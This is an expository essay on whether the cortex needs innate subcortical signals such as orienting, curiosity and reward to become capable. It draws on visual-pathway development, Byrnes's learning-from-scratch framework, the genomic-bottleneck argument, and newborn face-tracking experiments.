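# Whether Cortical Learning Needs Innate Subcortical Signals to Become Capable

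## The cortex, the structures beneath it, and the question

The cerebral cortex is the folded outer sheet of the mammalian forebrain. It supports perception, planning and, in humans, language, and it acquires most of what an adult knows by changing its own connections over a lifetime. The structures beneath it are called subcortical, and three of them come up often in this subject. The brainstem joins the brain to the spinal cord and controls breathing, sleep and much of movement. The hypothalamus, a small region just above it, regulates body temperature, hunger and hormones. The thalamus relays most sensory signals to the cortex and also carries signals between cortical areas. The earliest vertebrates, half a billion years ago, already had a forerunner of the cortex, so the popular terms "old brain" for the lower structures and "new brain" for the cortex are misleading.

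Much of this lower machinery already works at birth. It turns a newborn's eyes and head, makes the limbs twitch during sleep, and sends the cortex a stream of activity. Such a signal is innate if the genome, rather than the animal's own sensory experience, sets its form. The question is whether a learner like the cortex needs innate signals to become capable, or whether they only speed up its learning and direct it to certain subjects.

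### Two routes from the eye

Researchers have traced the wiring of vision further than that of any other sense. Light strikes the retina, whose output cells (the retinal ganglion cells) send long fibres out of the back of the eye. About 60% of these fibres cross to the other side of the brain, according to *Retinal waves in adaptive rewiring networks orchestrate convergence and divergence*. The fibres then take different routes.

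Some fibres from the retina end in the lateral geniculate nucleus, a part of the thalamus, which passes signals to the primary visual cortex, or V1, at the back of the head. From V1, a ventral stream of cortical areas runs along the underside of the brain and sorts objects into kinds, while a dorsal stream runs upwards and deals with motion and position. Other fibres end in the superior colliculus, a paired bump on the roof of the midbrain, the top part of the brainstem. Cells there drive the nerve centres that move the eyes. The colliculus also sends signals up to the cortex through the pulvinar, another part of the thalamus. In adults, several cortical areas send signals back down to the colliculus and influence where it points the eyes.

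The balance between the routes varies a lot by species. *Functional cell types in the mouse superior colliculus* reports that about 90% of ganglion cells in mice send input to the colliculus. The usual figure for primates is nearer 10%, so applying a mouse result about the colliculus to babies requires some justification.

At birth the collicular route is well ahead of the cortical one. Wilson and Prescott (2022), in *Scaffolding layered control architectures through constraint closure*, describe a newborn colliculus that can, with other brainstem circuits, select a target, launch a saccade (a quick jump of the eyes) and follow a moving object with a series of saccades. It represents the world coarsely and favours the edges of the visual field. The clearest measurements come from kittens, and Blumberg and Adolph (2023) collect them in *Protracted development of motor cortex constrains rich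 interpretations of infant cognition*. Electrical stimulation of the colliculus moves a kitten's eyes, limbs, whiskers and ears by two days of age. Stimulation of the motor cortex before day 60 produces movement at only 5% of electrode sites, and this figure reaches the adult level of about 67% between days 81 and 90.

Nobody can run that experiment on a healthy baby, so the human evidence is less direct. Some of it comes from a reflex. *Plasticity of Visual Pathways and Function in the Developing Brain* (Bourne and Morrone, 2017) reports that a newborn looking through one eye at a drifting pattern will follow it from the temple towards the nose, but won't follow it the other way until about 10 weeks. The usual interpretation is that the colliculus produces the early response and the cortex produces the later one, and measurements in infants with severe damage to the visual cortex fit this.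 The route through the thalamus to V1 becomes dominant after about two months. Before then, babies see shape, colour and fine detail poorly.

Even so, the ventral stream of the cortex already responds differently to different visual categories at two months. O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months* by scanning awake babies while they looked at pictures from 12 everyday categories. They had usable data from 101 two-month-olds. Activity also differed between animate and inanimate things, but only weakly. Its correlation with a model of that distinction was 0.20 at two months, 0.55 at nine months and 0.66 in adults. The babies had already been seeing for two months, so the result cannot separate what was innate from what they had learned. An artificial neural network arranged the same pictures in a similar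 way, which suggests that visual input alone could be enough to learn the categories.

Dates for the first appearance of a cortical ability deserve some suspicion, because they can depend partly on the test. Blumberg and Adolph put the start of cortical selectivity for the tilt of a line at around six weeks, and infer that younger babies tell tilts apart subcortically. The review *Postnatal Development of Visual Cortical Function in the Mammalian Brain* gives the same figure but adds that slower-changing patterns bring out the response at three weeks.

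Researchers also disagree about when the cortex begins to control eye movements. Blumberg and Adolph hold that the newborn cortex receives and processes input but does not influence movement, and that control emerges gradually from about three to six months. Liu, Raz and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence for discontinuity between infants and adults*, reply that the same data fit a cortical influence that is weak from the start and grows steadily. They admit that both accounts go well beyond the data. The disagreement matters less for the question of innate signals, because both sides accept that signals flow from subcortical structures into the cortex from the beginning. Liu and colleagues suggest that this upward flow may dominate at first and drive the cortex's learning.

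Another pathway complicates the two-route picture. In newborn marmosets, which are small monkeys, a strong connection runs from the retina to the pulvinar and on to MT, a cortical motion area, bypassing both V1 and the colliculus. It shrinks to a remnant by adulthood. Bourne and Morrone think this connection explains why MT matures early, and they cite scans of human babies four to seven weeks old in which the motion areas responded much as an adult's do while V1 lagged behind. They note that nobody had yet tested whether MT would still develop if the relevant part of the pulvinar were destroyed in a young animal.

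### Learning from scratch

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, divides the brain by whether its parts must learn to be useful, rather than by their position. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, the second post of the series *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, he describes a part as learning from scratch if its signals start out useless to the animal and become useful only through learning within the animal's lifetime. A blank flash drive learns from scratch in a trivial sense, since nobody can get anything useful out of it before putting something in.

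Byrnes hypothesizes that more than 90% of the human brain by volume forms a Learning Subsystem, made up of the cortex, the striatum (a deep forebrain structure that helps select actions) and the cerebellum (the dense structure at the back of the skull, best known for coordinating movement). The rest, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem. Its circuits do specific jobs from the start, including sending the Learning Subsystem rewards and other signals that shape what it learns. The thalamus doesn't fit neatly into either subsystem, because much of what it does is part of the cortex's own processing.

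Learning "from scratch" is different from being a "blank slate", though people often confuse the two. Byrnes allows for an innate learning algorithm (the rule by which connections change), an innate architecture (which areas connect to which, and to which senses), and innate hyperparameters (settings such as how fast connections change in a given region). A convolutional image-recognition network, for example, starts with random connection strengths, so its first answers are noise. Yet its designers have already built in a fair amount of knowledge about pictures by restricting each unit to a small patch of the image and making every patch share the same detectors. The network still learns from scratch, and a cortex with far more built-in design could too.

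A cortex that learns from scratch can still be useful at birth, because learning can begin in the womb. The cortex can learn there from sounds, movements and spontaneous activity, which is patterned firing that the developing nervous system generates without outside stimulation. A newborn's ability is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that the genome wired that ability into the cortex.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador offers the main alternative in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (2019). He argues that most animal behaviour comes from highly structured wiring, which the genome encodes in compressed form, rather than from clever learning algorithms, and that this wiring lets a young animal learn very fast. If this holds for the cortex, some of the help a young cortex gets is already in its own connections, and losing subcortical signals should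 do less harm than Byrnes's division would suggest. The two views are hard to separate because cells in a growing brain migrate, connect, fire and lose surplus connections in overlapping stages, with no moment at which the wiring stops and the learning starts.

### Five ways an innate signal could help

The simplest kind of help changes only the input the learner receives. When the colliculus turns a newborn's eyes towards a face, the visual cortex gets a face to learn from. Wilson and Prescott argue more generally that the colliculus, by selecting targets for the eyes, helps determine what the cortex sees and therefore learns.

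An innate signal can also label examples, indicating which ones belong together or what the right output would have been. Newborn rats and mice huddle, at first by seeking heat. If a pup meets an unusual odour while touching something warm and soft, it later stays close to an object with that odour, even when the object is no warmer than its surroundings. The warmth, which the pup detects without training, has labelled the odour as belonging to something to huddle against.

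Gating is control over when learning can happen, regardless of what is learned. The locus coeruleus, a small cluster of brainstem cells, releases noradrenaline across the cortex when an animal is alert, and cortical connections change more readily when noradrenaline is present. It adjusts the rate of learning without carrying information about what is being learned, such as faces or odours.

The brainstem may also help with the cortex's first wiring. During active sleep, the brainstem of an eight-day-old rat produces hundreds of thousands of small twitches a day, and each one sends sensory feedback to the cortex. At this age even the motor cortex behaves as a sensory area, with cells that fire after a movement rather than before it. The sensory map of the body that forms there lines up with the motor map that appears weeks later, so Blumberg and Adolph conclude that the sensory map lays the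 foundation for the motor one. The alignment makes that likely, but it does not show that the motor map would fail to form if the twitches stopped.

Finally, reward scores what the learner has just done without showing it the right answer. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can judge whether a song is good but has no instructions for singing one. The learning parts of its brain would work out how to sing by trial and error, and the result would look like instinct to an observer. Real songbirds are somewhat similar. Some of their dopamine-releasing cells send the song-control system signals that look like rewards for singing well, though it is unclear how the bird arrives at the score.

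A single signal can do several of these jobs. The warmth of a nest is probably both a reward and a label, and turning the eyes towards a face selects the input and, in effect, picks out a category.

### What "need" can mean

The claim that the cortex needs an innate signal for some ability could mean any of three things:

1. Without the signal, the ability never appears.
2. Without the signal, the ability appears, but more slowly.
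3. Without the signal, an ability of the same general kind appears with different content, as when an animal becomes expert at recognising something other than faces.

A made-up example shows how an innate signal can speed up learning without being necessary for it. Suppose that useful events, such as a face at a readable distance, fill 2% of a baby's views, and that innate orienting raises this to 20%. If the cortex needs 10,000 such views to learn to tell faces apart, a baby with orienting gets them in 50,000 views. A baby without it also learns to tell faces apart, but needs 500,000 views.

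Suppose the relevant connections also stop changing after 200,000 views, a deadline as invented as the other numbers. The baby without orienting has collected only 4,000 examples by then and never reaches 10,000. Lacking the orienting circuit now prevents the ability from appearing rather than just delaying it, even though both babies have the same learning algorithm. If the circuit had favoured hands over faces, the cortex might have learned as much about hands in the same time as it did about faces.

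Writers on the subject do not always distinguish these meanings. Wilson and Prescott define a scaffold as a faster process that constrains a slower one so that some product of the slower process "may be improved (or merely permitted)", which covers both a head start and a strict requirement. There is some reason for this looseness, as shown by their starting point, Hinton and Nowlan's simulation of how learning can guide evolution. An individual in the simulation has 20 two-way switches and gains nothing unless all 20 are right. If the genes fix every switch at random, the chance of success is 1 in 2<sup>20</sup>, about one in a million. If the genes fix only half and leave the others to trial and error during life, an individual needs only those ten to be correct by chance, which happens about once in a thousand. Success was already possible without learning, but learning makes it about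 a thousand times easier to reach, and in a population of limited size that can determine whether it ever occurs.

The ambiguity affects how to interpret an experiment. If researchers remove a signal and test the animal only once, while it is young, they cannot tell whether a missing ability is delayed or will never develop. If they test only the usual ability, they will miss anything the animal learned in its place.

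The question matters even more to anyone who hopes to build a capable brain-like system by working out the cortical algorithm and running it on a computer. If innate signals only save time, the builder can compensate with more data or better-chosen data. If they determine what is learned, the system may become capable without them, but at things nobody chose. Byrnes suspects that at least a few, such as a drive towards curiosity, are strictly necessary. If he is right, the builder must also work out what the hypothalamus and brainstem contribute, or invent something that does the same job.

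## Arguments that a cortical learner needs innate signals

Byrnes came to suspect that a few innate signals are strictly necessary by looking at the Steering Subsystem, his name for the hypothalamus and brainstem, from a builder's point of view. He sorted its ingredients into three categories. Category A holds whatever a learner needs to reach general intelligence, roughly the competence of an adult who understands the world and can carry out elaborate plans. Category B holds everything else in the human set: hunger, pain, disgust, fear of spiders, and the social instincts behind guilt, loyalty and love. Category C holds drives that no animal has but an engineer might invent, such as a drive to increase a company's bank balance.

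Byrnes distinguishes A from B by looking at how people differ. High-functioning sociopaths understand language, science and other people well enough to do impressive things, yet their social instincts are very unlike most people's. He makes the same point about autistic people, people with schizophrenia, and a patient called SM, who has no amygdala (a deep brain structure important for fear) and almost no negative social emotions. All of them have general intelligence, so he doubts that any social instinct is essential to it. But the comparison covers only people whose social drives are weak or unusual, so it leaves open whether a child with no social drives would learn to talk.

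### Curiosity, attention and the early stages of learning

Byrnes lists three entries in Category A, each with a question mark: a drive towards curiosity, a drive to attend to certain things (people, speech, perhaps technology), and signals that help set up the learner's architecture.

Curiosity here means a reward for finding something new or surprising. An animal that learns from reward makes no progress if its early, random actions never earn any, and a reward for novelty keeps it exploring until they do. Byrnes's evidence comes from game-playing programs, some of which made little progress until researchers rewarded them for novelty. This reasoning applies to a learner that chooses its own input, but not to a program trained on a fixed collection of text that people have chosen for it.

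However, curiosity alone does not direct a learner toward any particular subject. Byrnes imagines a curious learner that spends eternity running Rule 110 in its head. Rule 110 is a simple procedure for updating a row of black and white cells, and it generates endlessly complicated patterns. The learner might instead keep finding deeper regularities in the shapes of clouds and ignore people. He therefore expects a brain-like system to need something that forces its attention onto human activity, as he believes the human brainstem does with faces and speech.

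A real baby may not end up this way. People feed it, carry it and talk to it for much of its waking life, and hunger and warmth already give it reasons to care about them. An undirected learner in an ordinary home might still come to study people, but later. The worry is more serious for a computer system that can generate its own patterns without limit.

The cloud-watcher is also capable, but at something useless. To show a loss of general intelligence, the argument also needs the premise that people acquire most of their competence from other people. This is plausible, since a learner that ignored speech would miss language and nearly everything that others could have told it. If the premise is true, an innate signal that only changes what the cortex learns about could still determine how capable the cortex becomes.

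Byrnes thinks that a learner may need these drives only at the beginning. A knowledgeable system trying to invent a better solar cell will look for new information because it has learned that doing so helps, even if novelty itself no longer earns any reward. A system that knows nothing can't reason like this, so something else has to push it towards useful experience. If he is right, removing the drives from an adult would do little harm, and only removing them early in life would test whether a learner needs them to become capable.

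A commenter asked Byrnes why curiosity should come from the brainstem when it might arise from how the cortex and its neighbours are organised. Byrnes answered that learning to predict is different from being motivated to predict. The cortex adjusts its connections when its predictions fail, whatever the animal is doing. An animal whose only motive was to avoid failed predictions could sit in a dark room all day, and animals don't do that. He granted that signals from the cortex feed into the calculation of reward, and that it is then "a little bit arbitrary" whether to call the connecting circuit cortical or subcortical. His argument therefore supports the claim that the motive for novelty is innate more strongly than the claim that it is subcortical.

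The entry on architecture is the least developed of the three, and Byrnes calls his account of it vague. His example is that only part of the cortex receives the main reward signal. Some innate arrangement has to send rewards, error signals and settings such as learning rates to the right places, and he counts this routing as part of how the brain builds its architecture.

### Why the signals might have to come from outside the cortex

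Byrnes separately argues that if the cortex learns from scratch, the detector for an innate reaction has to be somewhere the genome controls the wiring. Mice run from a dark shape that expands overhead, which usually means a diving bird. A mouse's visual cortex may well come to represent such shapes, but which cells do so depends on what that mouse has seen, so the genome can't specify a connection from those cells to the circuits for running away.

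Byrnes argues that the brain has two visual systems because they do different jobs. The cortex finds patterns in whatever input it receives, while the superior colliculus detects a few things that mattered to the animal's ancestors. The same reasoning applies to training signals. A newborn can be rewarded for looking at faces only if some circuit can detect faces before the cortex has learned to.

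The argument assumes that genes cannot wire even a rough face detector inside the cortex. If they can, the training signal could come from that detector instead.

### Evolution as a supplier of training signals

In *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience*, Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016) argued that evolution gives the brain many specific things to learn. They used the machine-learning concept of a cost function, a number that measures how badly a network performs a task and that training is meant to reduce. They proposed that different brain areas reduce different cost functions, that these functions change as the animal grows, and that genes at least partly specify them.

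Proponents argue that a baby gets very few labelled examples and an enormous amount of unlabelled experience, and that there is no reason to assume a generic algorithm, however powerful, would extract from that experience what a human needs to know, in the order it is needed. Some of this information is statistically weak. For example, the direction of an adult's gaze may show what the adult is talking about, but a small shift in gaze changes very little of the image that reaches the baby, so an algorithm that tries to predict the whole image gains almost nothing by tracking it.

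Indigo buntings provide a clearer case. While still in the nest, they learn the patterns of the constellations, which they later use to choose a direction when they migrate. Hormones reverse this direction between the winter and summer flights. Nestlings gain nothing from the stars at the time, so an immediate practical benefit can't drive this learning.

Marblestone and colleagues call the signals that start this kind of learning "bootstrap cost functions". For example, a newborn could detect likely faces with a crude rule, such as two dark dots above a horizontal line. The brain could then use these detections as a reward, as a label, or to give the learning network more faces as input.

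Proponents of innate signals argue that a learner can become better than the crude detector that trains it, because it can pick up different cues. In a computer model by Shimon Ullman and colleagues, an innate circuit finds hands by the way they move things. A second network can learn from those examples what hands look like, and can then recognise a hand that is still. The two detectors make different mistakes, so each can help correct the other. The innate circuit only has to be right often enough to get learning started.

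The same paper also shows how much a learner could manage without innate signals. Objects rarely vanish from one moment to the next, so successive views usually show the same thing, and a learner can use that continuity in place of labels. Sight and hearing can also help train each other. Some experiments suggest that the visual cortex learns, without reward, the basics of recognising an object from different views. The case for innate signals is therefore much stronger for things like gaze than for ordinary objects such as cups and chairs.

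The paper is inconsistent about whether a cortical learner strictly needs innate signals or only needs less data when it has them. In one place it says that a bootstrap cost function is meant to reduce the amount of data required. Elsewhere it says that an unsupervised learner (one that gets no labels) would otherwise miss the relevant features. It also doesn't commit to a subcortical source, since it suggests that the circuits for a hand detector might be in the retina or in early visual areas of the cortex.

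Marblestone has since adopted Byrnes's division of the brain. In an essay for the magazine Asterisk, he names three ingredients of modern AI: architectures, learning rules and training signals. He thinks researchers have largely mastered the first two but barely explored the third. On his account, evolution "built a teacher inside the same brain". This teacher supplies rewards for intermediate things such as play, exploration and warmth, because survival and reproduction come too late to teach a young animal. The rewards differ between species. Beavers might be rewarded for picking up sticks, while young squirrels attend to acorns, even though the learning parts of their brains have much the same structure.

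The essay describes Byrnes's proposal for how a fixed set of circuits could teach abstract matters, even though the hypothalamus has no concept of a colleague or a joke. He proposes learned predictors called Thought Assessors, each of which takes in activity from the cortex and learns to predict one reaction of the Steering Subsystem. For example, laughter might begin as an innate reaction to mild danger when the animal is otherwise safe, as when somebody tickles a baby. A predictor of laughter strengthens its connections from the cortical cells that help it predict and weakens the rest. Over the years it comes to respond to more abstract mixtures of threat and safety, including jokes, so the innate reaction becomes attached to ideas that genes could not have specified.

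Marblestone cites some biological evidence that fits the theory. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine cell, which send signals to different compartments of the fly's learning centre, so even a small brain has many separate training signals. When a songbird practises, the dopamine signals that seem to reward it for singing well depend on how closely each note matches a song memorised from a tutor, and the error signals stop when the bird sings to a mate. These findings show that brains contain specialised teaching signals, but not how much an animal would fail to learn without them, and the songbird's signal depends on a song that the bird had to learn first. According to Asterisk, nobody has validated the theory's details, and doing so would probably take large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years.

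### Language as a product of attention

Language is the hardest test for the view that a few simple signals can direct a general learner, because many linguists have held that children must be born with machinery for grammar. Brett Reynolds (2026), in *An attentional-bias account of language emergence*, argues that evolution instead selected a "binding bias". Infants treat an event as especially reliable evidence when it involves somebody addressing them with eye contact and the rhythmic, sing-song speech adults use with babies.

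Reynolds builds on active inference, a theory in which the brain predicts its input and gives more weight to the prediction errors it estimates to be reliable. In this theory, attending to something means giving more weight to errors about it. If an infant gives more weight to errors about speech addressed to it, it learns more from that speech, and its own sounds become more like what it hears without a separate system for imitation.

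Reynolds's analogy is human echolocation. Some blind people learn to navigate by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes. The skill is complex, but evolution did not select for it in humans. It comes from general-purpose neural systems and much training. Reynolds concludes that the complexity of an ability is not evidence that evolution shaped special machinery for it, and that the same may be true of grammar.

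The echolocation analogy shows that a complex skill can arise without its own innate machinery, but not that language did. Few people learn to echolocate, while nearly all children learn to talk, and the bias is supposed to explain that difference. Reynolds proposes three tests: a study of newborns' preferences, a computer simulation that varies how strongly the learner weights different events, and a study of newborns' brain responses that uses near-infrared light to measure changes in blood oxygen through the skull.

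Reynolds also proposes that the bias explains why only humans develop language, but this claim is more open to challenge. *What animals can tell us about attentional prerequisites of language acquisition* reviews the evidence for uniquely human specialisations of attention and finds significant gaps between that evidence and the conclusions people draw from it. If apes turned out to have the same bias, it could not explain why only humans develop language, though children might still need it to learn to talk.

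### Structure already in the cortex

Zador's argument for innate wiring starts from the fact that animals have little time to learn. A colt walks within hours of birth, and a spider is ready to hunt as soon as it hatches. If two species reach the same adult performance, the one that is nearly competent at birth will tend to outcompete the other, because more of its young survive to breed. Related species of deer mice dig burrows of very different length and complexity, and a pup raised by foster parents of another species still digs like its biological parents.

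None of this shows that the innate part is in the cortex. Spiders have no cortex, and a program for burrowing could be in the brainstem or hypothalamus, where Byrnes would expect to find it. Zador's account of faces is more relevant, because he suggests that innate circuitry, including a face-selective area of the cortex, provides scaffolding for each person to learn particular faces.

Zador also calculates that the genome is too small to specify every connection in the brain. A human brain has about 10<sup>11</sup> neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, and naming the target of one connection takes about 37 bits (log<sub>2</sub> of 10<sup>11</sup>). A full wiring list would therefore need 10<sup>14</sup> × 37, or 3.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits. The genome has about 3 × 10<sup>9</sup> letters at two bits each, so the list is roughly 600,000 times too long. Genes must therefore encode rules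 for wiring rather than the wiring itself. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) have since used artificial networks to ask how such a compact genome can produce circuits that work with minimal learning.

The calculation rules out a cortex in which genes set every connection separately, but genes could still encode rules that produce useful structure, since a short rule can specify a great many connections. Zador himself notes that the visual and auditory cortex have quite similar wiring, as one would expect if the cortex runs one general algorithm in many places.

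A commenter on Byrnes's post about learning from scratch made the stronger objection that such learning is computationally intractable without strong built-in assumptions. Byrnes replied that he had trained a randomly initialised convolutional network on his laptop. The commenter then retreated to a more defensible claim that restates the deadline problem: there is a lot to learn and not much time, so any head start might be strictly necessary rather than just nice to have.

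The commenter pointed out that engineers invented convolutional networks because fully connected networks classified images poorly and needed a built-in bias towards local patterns. Byrnes agreed about the bias but denied that it counted against his view, since a convolutional network still learns from scratch.

Byrnes is right that built-in biases and learning from scratch are compatible, which refutes the claim that learning from scratch is impossible in principle. Zador mentions a theorem that every learning algorithm does badly on some kinds of data, so any successful learner must have some restrictions built in. But the theorem doesn't show whether those restrictions are architecture, starting connections or signals from elsewhere in the brain. The convolutional example doesn't show what evolution put into the cortex either.

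Byrnes argues that some brain circuits seem to mix their inputs at random on a small scale, which gives later cells a wide choice of combinations to use. If so, those cells have to learn what the combinations mean, and genes can't usefully set their starting connections. The commenter accepted this for the cerebellum and the fruit fly's learning centre but doubted that it holds in the cortex. The commenter also noted that cells in the visual cortex respond most to lines of a particular tilt, even in animals whose eyelids have been closed since before they could see. Byrnes asked whether spontaneous activity in the retina could have trained these cells, and the commenter agreed that blocking that activity badly disrupts the visual cortex.

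By the end, the commenter thought that a program learning from scratch could reach much the same state as a brain, perhaps more slowly, and that what evolution put in the cortex was probably not strictly necessary for that. The commenter still expected any faithful design for the cortex to contain a lot of genetic detail. The remaining disagreement was mostly about biology.

### A general algorithm with rich input

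Jeff Hawkins, who has run the brain-research company Numenta, gives the cortex a far larger role. Publishers Weekly's review of his book *A Thousand Brains* quotes its central idea as "the entire world is learned", in the form of objects located relative to other objects. Hawkins holds that all regions of the neocortex, the six-layered sheet that makes up most of the human cortex, use largely the same algorithm. He also thinks that builders of intelligent machines can ignore most of the complexity beneath the neocortex.

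Jacob Cannell took a similar position in a 2015 essay, *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*. He hypothesizes that evolution supplies a learning algorithm, reward machinery, a rough initial architecture and a small library of simple circuits, and that the brain learns every significant mental skill from there. He also argues that evolution favors short genetic designs, because extra code burdens a cell each time it copies itself and short designs are far easier to find than long ones. The human primary visual cortex contains about 200 million neurons, but a short set of instructions repeated many times could build it.

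Cannell's best evidence comes from animals and people whose cortex receives unusual input. In 2000 Sharma and colleagues redirected signals from the eyes of ferrets to the auditory cortex, which developed cells tuned to visual features and supported vision, though less well than a normal visual cortex does. Blind people who echolocate use "visual" cortex to process the echoes. A reader objected that none of these substitutes works as well as the original, and asked why the same skills develop in the same places in nearly everyone. Cannell answered that location could explain much of this, since the visual cortex becomes visual because it is closest to the visual input. An example from Marblestone and colleagues supports his answer. Literate adults have a cortical area for written words, and since writing depends on culture, genes alone can't determine where that area develops.

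These findings are strong evidence that one piece of cortex can learn many things, but much weaker evidence that it can do so without subcortical signals. The ferrets kept most of their subcortical structures, which could still have supplied rewards and controlled when connections changed. Blind echolocators have the same innate drives as other people and a good reason to practise.

*A Decade Later* (2025), a page from Cannell's company Vast, says that progress in AI has vindicated the essay. That progress does show how far general learning methods can go with enough data, and it counts against the view that each skill needs its own innate module. But engineers chose the data and training objectives for those systems, and innate signals may do much the same for a child.

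None of the writers discussed here argues that the cortex needs no innate help. Cannell's list includes reward machinery and some innate circuits, and Byrnes says Hawkins advocates much the same two-part model of the brain as he does. The writers disagree about how much innate help the cortex needs, how specific it must be, and whether good input could replace it.

### What each view predicts

None of these writers offers a full list of predictions, but their positions imply different results for the kinds of evidence that follow.

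| Evidence | If the cortex needs specific signals from below | If much of the structure is already in the cortex | If a general algorithm and rich input suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn behaviour | Preferences for faces or speech appear before the cortex could have learned them | The same preferences, perhaps with cortical control | Preferences are weak, or soon give way to experience |
| Recordings from an inexperienced brain | Selective cells beneath the cortex, few within it | Selective cells or suitable connections within the cortex | Little selectivity for particular categories in the cortex |
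| Loss of a signal early in life | An ability never appears, or the animal becomes expert in something else | Little lasting loss | A delay that more or better input can make up |
| Computer models given a baby's input | Poor learning of socially important things until a modeller adds the signals | Poor learning until a modeller adds the right structure | Good learning with enough input |

Newborn behaviour is the least useful evidence for deciding between the three views, because all of them allow for some innate preferences. Recordings from cells are more useful, although spontaneous activity may already have trained the recorded cells.

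The most informative experiment would remove an innate signal early and then supply the missing experience by other means. Suppose a young animal loses the circuit that turns its eyes towards faces, and an experimenter shows it as many faces as its siblings see. If it learns to tell faces apart on schedule, the circuit was only selecting input, and a builder could replace it with well-chosen data. If it still fails, the circuit must have done more, such as labelling the faces, rewarding attention to them or controlling when the cortex could learn.

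## What newborn babies attend to

Babies a few minutes old follow some patterns further than others. In *Visual following and pattern discrimination of face-like stimuli by newborn infants*, Goren, Sarty and Wu (1975) tested 40 newborns with a median age of nine minutes. They moved four patterns slowly past each baby: a simple drawing of a face, two versions with scrambled features, and a blank outline. The babies turned their eyes and heads furthest for the face. The delivery staff and experimenters wore masks over part of their faces, so the babies had seen very little of a real face.

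Most psychologists ignored this result for more than a decade, until Johnson, Dziurawiec and colleagues (1991) repeated the experiment in *Newborns' preferential tracking of face-like stimuli and its subsequent decline*. *CONSPEC and CONLERN* (Morton and Johnson, 1991) describes the procedure. An experimenter held each of 24 babies, all less than about an hour old, on her lap under a large protractor. She moved a white, head-shaped paddle to one side at about 5 degrees a second, showing the baby a face, a scrambled face or a blank. She had shuffled the paddles and could see only their plain backs, so she could not favour the face. On average the babies' eyes followed the face through 48 degrees, the scrambled face through 40 and the blank through 21. Most of the face's 27-degree advantage over the blank therefore came from having any features at all, which added 19 degrees, and the other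 8 came from putting them in the right places.

A further experiment with 41 newborns tested which aspects of the face mattered. The babies' eyes followed the face further than they followed three dark squares arranged upside down, or whole features in the wrong places. Their tracking of three squares in the correct positions for eyes and mouth did not differ reliably from their tracking of any other pattern, so the experiment left open how much detail a newborn needs.

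### Conspec and Conlern

Morton and Johnson proposed two mechanisms, Conspec and Conlern. Conspec contains a rough specification of a face, perhaps no more than three dark blobs in the positions of the eyes and mouth, and turns a baby towards anything that matches. It works even if the baby has never seen a face, and they placed it beneath the cortex, probably in the superior colliculus. Conlern is a mainly cortical process that learns what faces look like and starts to direct the baby's gaze at about two months. It need not be specialised for faces and could be a general learner that becomes expert in them because Conspec keeps turning the baby towards them.

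The two-mechanism account arose because existing results seemed to contradict each other. In a standard looking task, an experimenter shows a baby one pattern at a time, straight ahead, and measures how long the baby looks. Five-week-olds looked equally long at a face and at three altered versions of it, while ten-week-olds looked longest at the face. Since newborns had followed moving faces further than other patterns, the preference seemed to disappear after birth and then return.

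To check whether the task was responsible, the researchers sat babies of 5, 10 and 19 weeks on an adult's lap in a motorised chair. The pattern stayed still while the chair turned through 90 degrees, so the babies had to turn their eyes and heads to keep it in view. The 38 five-week-olds followed the face further than any altered version, but the older babies followed all four patterns about equally. Five-week-olds thus preferred the face only when they had to turn towards it, and ten-week-olds only when it was straight ahead. Neither a single mechanism that faded and recovered nor a tracking task that was simply more sensitive would produce this reversal.

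The researchers also split the youngest group by age. The 21 babies aged 23 to 30 days followed the face further than two of the three altered patterns, but the 17 babies aged 34 to 43 days showed no reliable preference. Morton and Johnson attributed this dip, between about four and six weeks, to the maturing cortex starting to inhibit the subcortical pathway. They suggested that the cortex takes control of looking over the second and third months, using what Conlern has learned by then.

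The date of the dip is less certain than this account suggests. A reliable preference in 21 babies and an unreliable one in 17 slightly older babies does not show that the two groups differ. The older babies in the chair may also have followed every pattern well enough to hide a preference. Mondloch, Lewis and colleagues (1999) provide better support in *Face Perception During Early Infancy*. They used the same looking method at birth, 6 weeks and 12 weeks. They found that newborns preferred faces, a preference that is probably subcortical, and they attributed changes at the two later ages to growing cortical influence.

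The subcortical bias seems to persist after the handover. Johnson, Senju and Tomalski (2014) report in *The two-process theory of face processing* that adults still move their eyes faster towards face-like patterns than towards the same patterns upside down. They had earlier assumed that the pathway became inactive or had only indirect effects in adults. The adult results fit better with the idea that the bias continues to operate and the cortex overrides it in some tasks.

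### Faces, or anything top-heavy?

Newborns see only coarse, high-contrast patterns, and a face seen close up is one, so they might prefer faces merely because faces are easy to see. Morton and Johnson countered this explanation with an experiment by Kleiner, who made a pattern that had the same amount of contrast at each level of detail as a drawn face but did not look like a face. If visibility were all that mattered, newborns should have looked at the two equally, but they looked at the face 69% of the time.

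*Newborn's Preference for Faces* (Umilta, Simion and Valenza, 1996) tested whether a face-like arrangement attracts newborns more than parts that are easier to see. The researchers showed babies aged one to six days two still patterns side by side, each a head shape containing three squares. The babies looked longer at squares in a face-like arrangement than at the same squares upside down. When both arrangements were upside down, they preferred striped squares to solid black ones, which newborns see less well. The researchers then paired a face made of black squares with an upside-down arrangement of striped squares. The babies looked longer at the face, even though its parts were harder to see.

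However, an upright face also has more in its top half than in its bottom half, with two eyes above one mouth. *Newborns' Preference for Faces* (Turati, Simion and colleagues, 2002) tested this top-heaviness separately from resemblance to a face. Among lopsided patterns that did not look like faces, newborns preferred one with two squares at the top to one with two at the bottom. They showed no reliable preference between a face and a top-heavy pattern that did not look like a face. When the researchers moved a face-like triangle of squares into the lower half of the head and an inverted triangle into the upper half, the babies looked almost twice as long at the inverted one. The researchers concluded that newborns prefer patterns with more in the upper part, and that they prefer faces because faces are patterns of this kind. They also noted that Kleiner's face was more top-heavy than the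 pattern she compared it with.

Johnson and colleagues reply that a preference for top-heavy patterns cannot be the whole explanation. In experiments by Farroni and others, newborns preferred an upright face only when its features were dark on a light background. Light from above usually leaves the eyes and mouth in shadow, so a face detector should respond to dark features. A preference for top-heavy patterns would not explain why the features must be dark. The newborns' preference also depends on where the features sit relative to the outline.

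These replies describe the bias more precisely, but they do not show that it is specific to faces. A preference for dark, top-heavy features inside a border would fit nearly all of the results. Whether the bias is specific to faces matters less for cortical learning than the long dispute might suggest, because few things near a newborn other than faces fit that description.

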